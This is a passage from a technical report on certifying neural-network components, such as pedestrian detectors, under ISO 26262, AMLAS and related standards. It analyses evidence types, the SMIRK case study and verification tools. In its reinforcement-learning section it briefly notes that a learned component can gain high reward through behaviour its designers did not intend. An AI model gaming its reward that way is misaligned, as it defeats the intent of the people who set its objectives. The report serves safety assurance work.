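Engineers could not easily have written such a rule anyway. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that rules can only partly define a human category such as "pedestrian", and that examples are needed for the rest. A rule about upright figures with two moving legs would leave out a person in a wheelchair. Partial rules are still useful. If every pedestrian is under 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, the software can discard any pedestrian detection taller than that.

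### The effect on ISO 26262's methods

The software part of ISO 26262 lists 83 methods, from coding guidelines to test techniques. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated how many of its verification and testing methods remain usable if the component has no complete specification, or if people cannot interpret the implementation. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs:

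| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki do not give a figure for that case, but a method would have to work despite both, so at most 26% of the listed verification methods and 52% of the listed testing methods could still apply. These percentages do not measure how much confidence each method adds.

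### Sorting the 49 types of evidence

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) is a NASA report on the evidence that aircraft systems with neural networks would need. It covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. The table below applies its recommendations and the two analyses of ISO 26262 to Nair and colleagues' 49 evidence types, for a network that only detects pedestrians and is surrounded by conventional code.

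The grouping is an inference from these sources, not a published classification. It resembles how Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki sorted ISO 26262's software techniques into usable, adaptable and inapplicable. For example, a rule against giving one variable name several uses has no counterpart in a trained network.

| Group | Types of evidence | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over (25) | Hazards; accidents; risk analysis results; measures against hazards | A network fails as code does, by giving a wrong output | Salay and colleagues |
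| | Initial description of the system; architecture | The network is one part of an ordinary system | Agogino and colleagues |
| | Plans for safety management, configuration management, project monitoring, project risk, communication and operation; records of work done | The ordinary system process still surrounds the network's development | Agogino and colleagues |
| | Competence of developers and testers | Choosing a suitable network takes expertise | Agogino and colleagues |
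| | Competence of operators | Drivers still have to correct malfunctions | Salay and colleagues |
| | Object code; integration and performance testing results | Installing a trained network follows conventional processes | Agogino and colleagues |
| | System, acceptance, operational, non-operational and reliability testing results; simulation results; service history of the system | Black-box methods do not depend on how the component works inside | Salay and colleagues |
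| Needs a new definition (18) | Requirements; assumptions and conditions | They must also cover the data | Agogino and colleagues |
| | Hazard causes | They now include faults in the training data | Salay and colleagues |
| | Traceability | Links to behaviour stop at the data | Agogino and colleagues |
| | Test cases; unit, functional and normal range testing results | There is no complete specification to derive them from | Salay and Czarnecki |
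| | Stress and robustness testing results; model checking; theorem proving | They need a substitute property, such as a stable answer when the image changes slightly | Agogino and colleagues |
| | Plans for development, verification and modification; tool support | Collecting data and training become development steps | Agogino and colleagues |
| | Specification and service history of reused components | Retraining a reused network changes it | Salay and colleagues |
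| Loses its meaning (6) | Design specification; source code | The layers are generic, and the behaviour is in the weights | Salay and colleagues |
| | Review results; inspection results; static analysis results | People cannot interpret the weights | Salay and Czarnecki |
| | Structural coverage | Individual neurons have no clear meaning | Agogino and colleagues |

The last group applies only to the network itself, since the supplier can still review and analyse the surrounding code and measure its coverage. The group has only six types of evidence, but they are the ones that let an assessor see how a program reaches its result. Without them, the assessor depends much more on tests.

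### Hazards, plans and whole-car tests

No matter how the supplier builds the detector, the car can fail to brake for a pedestrian or brake hard on a clear road, so the hazard analysis starts the same way. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki would widen the analysis, because ISO 26262 limits hazards to the effects of malfunctions. A driver who has come to trust the detector may stop watching the road and lose the skill to step in, even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

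Configuration management also applies to the network, but with more items to control. The supplier has to record the images, the labels, the training settings and the final weights. The weights have to be recorded because repeating the training on the same data can produce a different network.

The architecture carries over only because the network has a narrow task. If a single network turned raw sensor data directly into braking commands, there would be no separate detector or braking rule to describe. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

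### Requirements, tests and traceability

The supplier can still state a top-level requirement to detect pedestrians and link it to a hazard. But the more detailed requirements have to describe the data, for example by specifying how many images show rain or darkness. Agogino and colleagues regard the data themselves as instances of the requirements.

However, a labelled image specifies much less than a rule does. Requirement SW-31 determines whether the software may request full braking for any series of distances, including those nobody has tried. A set of 100,000 labelled images gives the right answer only for those images. Salay and Czarnecki therefore reject the training set as a substitute for a specification. The set may contain few of the most dangerous situations, because these are rare, and the network may learn details that have nothing to do with pedestrians. Training is not verification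 either, because it is designed to make the network fit the training images.

Testers can still show the network an image and compare its answer with the label, but passing or failing means something different than it does for the hand-written function. When that function fails a test, a programmer can usually find the error and correct it. A network will almost always fail some tests, so the requirement has to allow a failure rate, such as 30 missed pedestrians in 10,000. Engineers can retrain the network with more images like the ones it missed, but this can change the whole network and make it miss pedestrians it used to detect.

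A passed test also supports fewer conclusions about a learned component than about the hand-written rule. Testers of the rule can treat all times below 1.5 seconds as one class and concentrate on values near that boundary. Testers of a learned pedestrian detector can't do this, because nobody has written down where the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" lies among all possible images.

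Mathematical tools can partly make up for this. Agogino and colleagues describe tools that can prove a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a chosen one. Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but only those close to the chosen image, and the network's answer could still be wrong for all of them. The tools are also limited in the size of network they can handle.

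Traceability has the most misleading outcome, because the record can still look complete:

| | Hazard | Requirement | Design | Implementation | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | H-2 | SW-31 | D-9 | brake.c, lines 210–211 | T-88, T-89 |
| Learned detector | H-1 | Detect pedestrians | Layers and training settings | All 20 million weights | 10,000 labelled images |

The second row has no gaps, but the assessor learns very little from it, since any other requirement on the detector would link to the same 20 million weights. The assessor can no longer use the record to find behaviour that nobody asked for. In the hand-written program, the line that lowered the threshold below −20 °C stood out because no requirement mentioned temperature. If every snowy image in the training set showed an empty road, the network might learn to treat snow as a sign that nobody is there, and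 the assessor could not discover this by looking for a line without a matching requirement.

Agogino and colleagues acknowledge this gap for perception. The gap is much smaller for networks with a few measured inputs, such as airspeed and altitude, because engineers can easily link those data to the operating conditions.

### Design documents, code review and coverage

A design specification for the detector would list its layers and connections. Salay and colleagues call that structure a generic execution layer, because training implements the function. With different training data, the same layers could detect road signs instead.

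Losing code review matters particularly for this detector because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could recognise bad logic even without a specification, if the logic were readable. The earlier analysis of ISO 26262 classed walkthroughs, a form of review, as adaptable. That classification would be more accurate if someone found a reliable way to make a network's reasoning readable.

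Static analysis can still find an overflow in the code that runs the network, but not a weakness in detecting children.

For a learned component, structural coverage loses its main use, revealing code that no requirement calls for. A tool could count how many neurons the tests activate, but an inactive neuron does not indicate a missing requirement when nobody knows what that neuron contributes. Agogino and colleagues suggest extracting rules from the network instead, such as "whenever these neurons are active, the answer is 'pedestrian'", and checking that the tests exercise each rule. This is more informative than counting neurons because each rule describes a pattern of behaviour.

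### Unsafe without a fault

Suppose the network misses a person under an umbrella because few training images contained umbrellas, and the car hits that person. The network has worked as trained, no part has broken, and no programmer has made a mistake. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

A hand-written function can also fail without a fault, as when a working radar reports a metal bridge as an obstacle. For a learned component, this is the usual kind of failure, because even a well-trained network produces some wrong outputs.

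These mistakes are not random in the way that hardware failures are. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input. If it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. Its probability of failure is therefore the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

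P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x with a wrong answer

If a network detects every pedestrian except those under umbrellas, its failure rate depends on the weather:

| Pedestrians | Network's answer | Share in a dry city | Share in a rainy city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an umbrella | Right | 99% | 90% |
| Under an umbrella | Wrong | 1% | 10% |
| **Probability of missing a pedestrian** | | **1%** | **10%** |

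A failure rate for a learned component means little unless the supplier also states where that rate applies, because the same network can fail ten times as often in a rainy city as in a dry one.

Systematic mistakes also make it risky to rely on repeated chances to detect the same object. Pai's example is an aircraft braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The safety assessment allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight of missing a sign. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai allows about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each. The system examines 12 images of every sign.

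Suppose one detection in 12 images were enough to warn the crew. If the misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target, because 0.49¹² is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. But successive images of the same sign look much alike. If the network either detected a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, it could miss no more than 0.02% of signs and still meet the target. The supplier therefore needs evidence about how the misses are correlated as well as how often they occur.

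ISO 21448 describes the problem more clearly than the evidence required. According to Salay and Czarnecki, it addressed performance limits through hazard analysis, vehicle tests and field tests, but set no detailed requirements for developing the software. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review by Florian Tambon and colleagues, found no strict criteria in the standard for problems such as inputs unlike the training data. Both judgements predate the 2022 edition.

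### Research up to 2020

That review gives the best overview of the early research on certifying machine learning. Tambon and colleagues searched seven databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020, mainly on transport, and got 13,464 results. Most came from Google Scholar and were irrelevant. After removing duplicates, reading abstracts and scoring the quality of each paper, they kept 213 and added four that other papers had cited repeatedly. They sorted the 217 papers into six themes:

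| Theme | Question for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Does it still work when images differ from the training data? |
| Uncertainty | Can it recognise when it does not know? |
| Explainability | Can people understand why it reported a pedestrian? |
| Verification | Can tests or proofs show that it behaves correctly? |
| Safe reinforcement learning | If a component learns by trial and error, can it avoid dangerous actions? |
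| Direct certification | What would a complete certification process require? |

Only 14 papers, about 6%, proposed a way to certify a system directly. The others mostly solved one technical problem in a general setting. A supplier could combine several of these solutions and still not know whether an assessor would accept the result.

The review may undercount work on direct certification because it excluded position papers, workshop papers and research proposals, where people often first suggest new certification processes. A somewhat higher count would matter little, since Tambon and colleagues also found that no certification method for machine-learning software existed at the time.

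The experiments were also far from real driving. The most common datasets included MNIST, a set of black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, while a two-megapixel camera image has more than 2,500 times as many pixels. Small images are reasonable for developing a method, because the experiments are quick and need little computing power, but they are weak evidence that it would work on a street at night, especially for proof methods that become harder to apply as networks grow. Some papers did use street scenes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

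Industry was already interested. About 40% of the papers came from companies or from collaborations between companies and universities.

### What newer reviews add

The gap between research and certification remained in 2024, when *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* described it as significant and proposed a new classification of the research to help close it. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) found that existing guidelines for aircraft systems, software and data did not entirely cover AI, although EASA had by then published guidance for some uses of machine learning.

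The main change is that researchers now pay more attention to evidence from systems in operation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies, drawn from 2,590 database records and from citations and recent conferences. The number of studies grew substantially after 2023. The review covers tools that detect changes in incoming data, log decisions, and record where the training data came from. Some release systems can also automatically block a new model that misses a safety threshold or lacks a record of its origin.

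For the pedestrian detector, such a tool might warn engineers that the camera's images now contain many more umbrellas than the training images did. Such warnings help address failure without a fault, because the supplier can no longer assume that a component safe at release will stay safe as its surroundings change.

The evidence that these tools work is limited. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings or over long periods. Nair and colleagues had found the same weakness in research on conventional software.

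The new review is also less comparable to Tambon's than its date suggests, because it covers the responsible use of AI in many industries, including fairness and privacy, rather than what an assessor needs for certification. Its selection criteria were hard to apply consistently. The two screeners' agreement was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and 0.28 on full texts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team could easily have chosen a different set of studies, so the general trend towards monitoring is more reliable than any exact count.

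### Interpretability as a substitute for design documents

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network reaches its answers. If they succeeded, reviewers could again examine the detector's logic, and the supplier might be able to explain its design.

The simplest approach is to choose a model that people can read. A decision tree is a series of explicit questions, and a nearest-neighbour method can show which training examples led to a decision. Agogino and colleagues compare reading such a model to inspecting a software design. These methods usually cannot handle problems as complex as camera images by themselves. In a combined design, a neural network condenses the image and a nearest-neighbour method makes the final decision. The assessor can see which stored pedestrian images the new image resembled, but not why the network encoded them similarly.

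Other researchers search an ordinary trained network for patterns that match human concepts. Suppose they find a pattern of active neurons that seems to represent "person close ahead". The supplier can then translate the requirement "if a person is close ahead, report a pedestrian" into a condition on those neurons and check it with a tool. This would restore a meaningful link between the requirement and the implementation.

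The link is only as reliable as the match between the pattern and the concept. If the pattern does not appear for a person under an umbrella, the car will not brake, even if the proof is correct.

Fully explaining how a large network works has proven difficult. Models that can represent more complex behaviour are usually harder to interpret, as Salay and Czarnecki point out.

A supplier would be unwise to plan a certification around a full account of how a pedestrian detector works, though such an account may still be possible because the detector is far smaller than a large language model.

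Even a complete account of how a trained network works would not do everything a design document does. Engineers write a design before the code to record what they intend, so an assessor can compare the code with it. An account extracted from the network describes only what training produced. Requirements that a supplier writes by reading the finished program have the same limitation. If a detector treats snow as a sign of an empty road, an accurate account will include that rule but will not show that it is a mistake.

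A human reviewer would recognise the mistake immediately, so interpretability is a more promising replacement for code review than for design documents. Even a partial explanation could reveal a dangerous shortcut. The supplier would have to repeat the analysis after each retraining, because a slightly different training set can completely change the network's internal structure.

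## Evidence built from data, training and model testing

An assessor who cannot read a pedestrian detector's logic can still examine its training data, how the supplier trained it, and its outputs on new images. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a method for this in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. Each of its six stages produces artefacts and an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and together the arguments form a safety case for the component.

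| Stage | Main artefacts | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets them in its stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and results of validating them | They capture the intent of the stage 1 requirements, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | The data are good enough to train and test the model |
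| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The team chose and trained the model suitably |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and a log | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected wrong outputs, and integration test results | The component stays safe inside the whole system |

The argument assumes that stage 1 starts from the right system requirements. If the hazard analysis overlooked a danger, AMLAS will not find it.

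In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and published the code, the data and all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It is still a useful example because anyone can check the numbers.

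### Scoping and requirements

SMIRK's radar detects objects, and its software calculates the time to collision. If this time is below 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one and a monitor accepts the image, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team identified two hazards, much the same as those for the hand-written function: missing a pedestrian, and braking for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone.

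The operating conditions are deliberately easy: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Within them, the network has to meet these requirements:

- It detects pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces no more than one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
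- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least 10 images a second.

It must also detect people regardless of their size, appearance or upright pose. People sitting or lying on the road are outside its scope.

The 93% figure comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of accidents. An assessor could confirm that the network meets the requirement without knowing how many people the car would hit.

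### From a failure target to an error rate

Pai shows how to derive such a number for the aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, and the camera supplies 12 images of each one. In Pai's design, the system confirms a sign once the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses the sign if the network fails in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, then:

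P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result rises steeply with *p*:

| Chance of a miss in one image | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ |

A miss rate of 12.4% just meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

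The margin also determines how many test images the supplier needs. Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. A standard inequality then gives:

n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400 independent images

In reality, the misses are not independent, because successive frames look similar and whatever makes the network miss a sign in one will probably still be there in the next. Pai accepts this, but argues that assuming independence is good enough for setting the requirement as long as the supplier verifies the system on real sequences. That verification is essential, because a network could miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and always detect the others. It would meet the 10% requirement for single images but still miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

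SMIRK's published test results show how strongly misses can cluster. The network alone missed pedestrians in 0.14% of the images that contained one within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high.

### Data requirements and datasets

AMLAS asks for data requirements under four headings. SMIRK has 20 of them, including these:

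| Property | Question | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the operating conditions? | Every image shows a road from the height and angle of the car's camera |
| Completeness | Do they cover the whole range? | Pedestrians appear at every distance from 10 to 100 metres |
| Balance | Are important groups well represented? | The mix of people is fair with respect to gender and age |
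| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | The box around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary |

A table links these requirements to the requirements on the model, which restores part of the traceability that a learned component loses. For example, if the network places pedestrians in the wrong position, the assessor can use the table to find the relevant rules for drawing boxes, but not the weights responsible.

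Each heading addresses a problem that has occurred in practice. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. In another study, an eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements over labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

The supplier needs three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second. An independent team fills the third, the verification data, with difficult cases and keeps it hidden from the developers. If the developers could see those cases, they could tune the model to pass them without fixing the general weakness they reveal.

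SMIRK's data come from the simulator, which has eight human figures and five simple shapes. The team put different figures in each set:

| Dataset | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

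This is a demanding split, because the training images included no children or road workers. But the 202,712 pedestrian images in the verification set show only three figures, each walking or running through the same 616 scenarios. That is about 110 images of each figure per scenario, so the set provides far less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

### Training and test results

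The team trained YOLOv5s, a widely used object detector with about 7.5 million weights. They recorded such choices and their reasons in the AMLAS development log. One important choice was the score above which SMIRK reports a pedestrian. A lower threshold detects more pedestrians but also produces more false positives. The team chose 0.448 because it kept false positives on the development data within the limit.

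Testers count a detection as correct if the network's box overlaps the true box enough. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and SMIRK requires a result of at least 0.5. If each box contains 100 pixels and they share 60, the result is 60/140, or 0.43, and the detection counts as a false positive. Braking would still be right, because there is a person in the box. An error in a model test therefore does not necessarily mean that the system would behave dangerously, and the team also had to test the whole system.

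Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

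The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so the first row understates how well the network did. The largest error in locating a pedestrian was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit.

The last row shows that SMIRK, with the monitor, fails a written requirement, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement covers 99% of sequences, which allows 1% to fail, but the test report uses a limit of 3%, which SMIRK passes.

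The limit on false positives is also less strict than it looks, because nearly all the test images contain a pedestrian. In the internal test, only 4,095 of the 105,588 images within 80 metres had no pedestrian. A limit of 0.1% of all the images allows 105 false positives, so the network could mistake a cone or sphere for a person in about one of every 39 images without a pedestrian and still pass. By itself, the network made this mistake in roughly one in ten of those images.

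### The monitor for unfamiliar images

Because of those mistakes, SMIRK has a monitor that rejects images that do not resemble the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses each image by about 97% and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned only from the training data, so it reconstructs similar images well and different ones badly. SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and does not brake if that average exceeds 0.004.

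The monitor rejected every simple shape that the network had mistaken for a person, but it also rejected people. In the verification data, it removed 307 false positives within 80 metres. It also removed 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, where there is least time to brake. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly, so one wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for that person at all.

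The results by subgroup show whom it rejected. These are the shares of pedestrian images missed at all distances, calculated from the published counts:

| Group | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Male road worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
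| At the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK still meets its main requirements for them. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed 0.6% of children.

The road worker is the more serious problem. The monitor rejected 2,546 correct detections of him and only 13 of the woman, probably because nobody in the training data wore clothes like his. The counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all pedestrians is well below it. SMIRK is also required to detect people regardless of their appearance, so an assessor should have asked for the miss rate for him.

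This weakness comes from the design as well as from the data. An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a harmless object or an unusual person, and the reconstruction error doesn't show which. SMIRK responds to both by not braking, which reduces ghost braking but causes it to miss some pedestrians. Warning the driver or braking gently might be safer when an unfamiliar object is on a collision course.

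The monitor's success against ghosts was also measured on cones, cubes and other plain shapes, whereas real roads have statues and advertisements with people on them. Borg and colleagues say that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of the negative examples. They also switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, because its results at that range were highly unreliable.

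### Deployment

At the last stage, the supplier tests the component inside the whole system. AMLAS also requires a log of the wrong outputs that engineers expect, with a safe response to each. For example, a detector may lose a pedestrian for a few frames, and the car can assume the pedestrian is still there because a person cannot disappear that quickly. The system must also check that its assumptions still hold while it runs. If the supplier trained a detector only on daylight images, the car could measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk.

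SMIRK's tests vary the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed, direction and distance from the car, as well as the car's speed. That gives 2,430 combinations, which the team reduced to 25 scenarios by requiring only that every pair of values occur together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. Better detection would not have prevented the two collisions. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away.

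AMLAS requires evidence that a simulator represents the real environment. SMIRK avoids this requirement because the simulator is its operating environment, so its results provide little evidence of how it would perform on a real road.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to replace structural coverage measures, such as MC/DC, with neuron coverage for neural networks. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold. If tests cover 900 of 1,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 90%.

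DeepXplore, a 2017 tool, uses this measure to generate tests. It alters an image until the outputs of several networks trained for the same task differ, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. When the outputs differ, at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. Another tool, DeepTest, applies changes such as blur or rain to road images and checks whether the steering changes when it should not. Both tools found many errors, and Hawkins and colleagues list them as possible sources of verification evidence. These results do not show that coverage helped, because searching for differences in output can find errors by itself.

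Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the value of coverage more directly in 2020. They added higher neuron coverage as a goal to existing methods for generating images that cause a network to make errors. The resulting tests found fewer faults, looked less natural and produced a narrower range of outputs. This resembles the result for conventional software on the four avionics systems, where random tests outperformed tests generated for MC/DC.

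Neuron activation is also little guide to which situations the tests covered. A few hundred varied street scenes might activate nearly every neuron in the pedestrian detector without including an umbrella. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda based partly on an expert seminar, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also say that neural coverage gives limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. A supplier would do better to report coverage of the operating conditions, such as how many tests show a child in rain.

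### Proving properties of a neural network

A proof can cover every input in a given range, provided somebody can state mathematically what the network should do. Many networks use neurons that output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise, which makes such proofs possible. Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 2 and two neurons:

a = max(0, x − 1)  
b = max(0, 1 − x)  
output = a + b

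An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Both can reach 1, so the output is at most 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because the two neurons never reach 1 together. An exact method considers the cases:

1. If x is at least 1, b is 0 and the output is x − 1, which is at most 1.
2. If x is below 1, a is 0 and the output is 1 − x, which is at most 1.

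Each neuron can be on or off, so every added neuron doubles the number of possible cases, and 300 neurons give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools use the quick method to rule out most cases and split only the rest.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Its original rules filled a table of about 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce them. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, about 13,000 weights and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

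In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check whether these networks satisfied certain properties. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property for the whole range of inputs it covers, including situations that no tester tried. Reluplex proved several properties and found a counterexample to another.

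ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are a few measured quantities with clear meanings. Nobody can write a similar property for the pedestrian detector, since no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian. For images, engineers usually prove instead that the network's output stays the same when a given image changes slightly. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a network stable when pixel values change by less than 0.06 does little to show how it will perform in rain.

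The size of the network matters too, though tools have improved a great deal. In 2022, the annual competition for neural network verification included an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network and 18 times as many as SMIRK's detector. The properties still concerned small changes to single images, with anywhere from one pixel to all of them altered. The tools have therefore improved faster at handling larger networks than at checking more useful properties.

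Zheng and colleagues also see severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on very broad data. They suggest proving properties of the parts around the model instead. For example, a monitor could switch control to a simpler, verified controller when the learned one is about to break a safety rule. This approach is sensible, but the monitor needs information such as the positions of pedestrians, which may come from another neural network.

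### Components that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learning component tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from a reward, so there is no labelled dataset to examine. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three datasets of AMLAS with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The development log must include the reward, because a component can get a high reward by behaving in ways its designers did not want.

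Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that started near the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further trials and analysed it with a model checker:

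| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of trials | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of trials | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, although it had appeared ready in the random trials. This is a good reason to use testers who look for difficult cases.

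The evidence is weak even for the requirements that passed. With 500 trials, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 65%, so it does not show that the true rate is at least 60%. An average of 15.5 time steps also does not show that every journey stayed below 20. The model checker adds little assurance, because its probabilities come from the same kind of trial. Its formula for reaching the goal, as printed, refers to the state in which the vehicle has hit the obstacle. The results suggest that this is only a slip in the paper, but in a real project, a proof of that formula would support the wrong claim.

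Imrie and colleagues recommended going back to the data stage but did not report a retrained vehicle that passed, so the deployment stage only describes what a team would do. They leave for future work the use of a physical robot and the question of whether evidence from a simulator holds outside the simulator.

### Driving models that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and outputs driving actions. A passenger might tell a car driven by such a model to reverse while a child is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for this new kind of hazard. Engineers list common situations, such as changing lanes or approaching an intersection, and work out which instructions would be dangerous in each. They also list safe instructions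 and their expected results, because the car must still follow safe instructions to reach its destination.

RAISE provides two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts suitable ones. Yu and colleagues used both in a partial safety case for SimLingo, a camera-only driving model that runs in a simulator.

RAISE organises evidence more than it creates it. In its last step, the engineer searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. If nobody has measured how often the system prevents the car from reversing towards a child, the argument will usefully show that this evidence is missing, but an assessor would still need the tests.

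Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work, along with conflicts between the model's visual input and the passenger's instructions. These may be the hardest cases. "Go now" could be safe, or it could be fatal if there is a cyclist the passenger has not seen, so a list of dangerous instructions cannot classify it in advance. The car has to detect the cyclist first, but a model that turns images directly into actions may have no separate detector for which a supplier could set a requirement like SMIRK's 7% limit.

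## What standards and regulators accept for learned components

A supplier who has followed AMLAS still needs an authority to accept the result. In civil aviation, neither the FAA nor EASA had a finished set of rules for learned components in December 2026. Both decide case by case, and so far they favour roles in which a mistake does limited harm. They have published much of their reasoning, which indicates what they would accept in place of the evidence that a neural network cannot supply. For cars, the relevant documents include ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600.

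### Law, guidance and drafts

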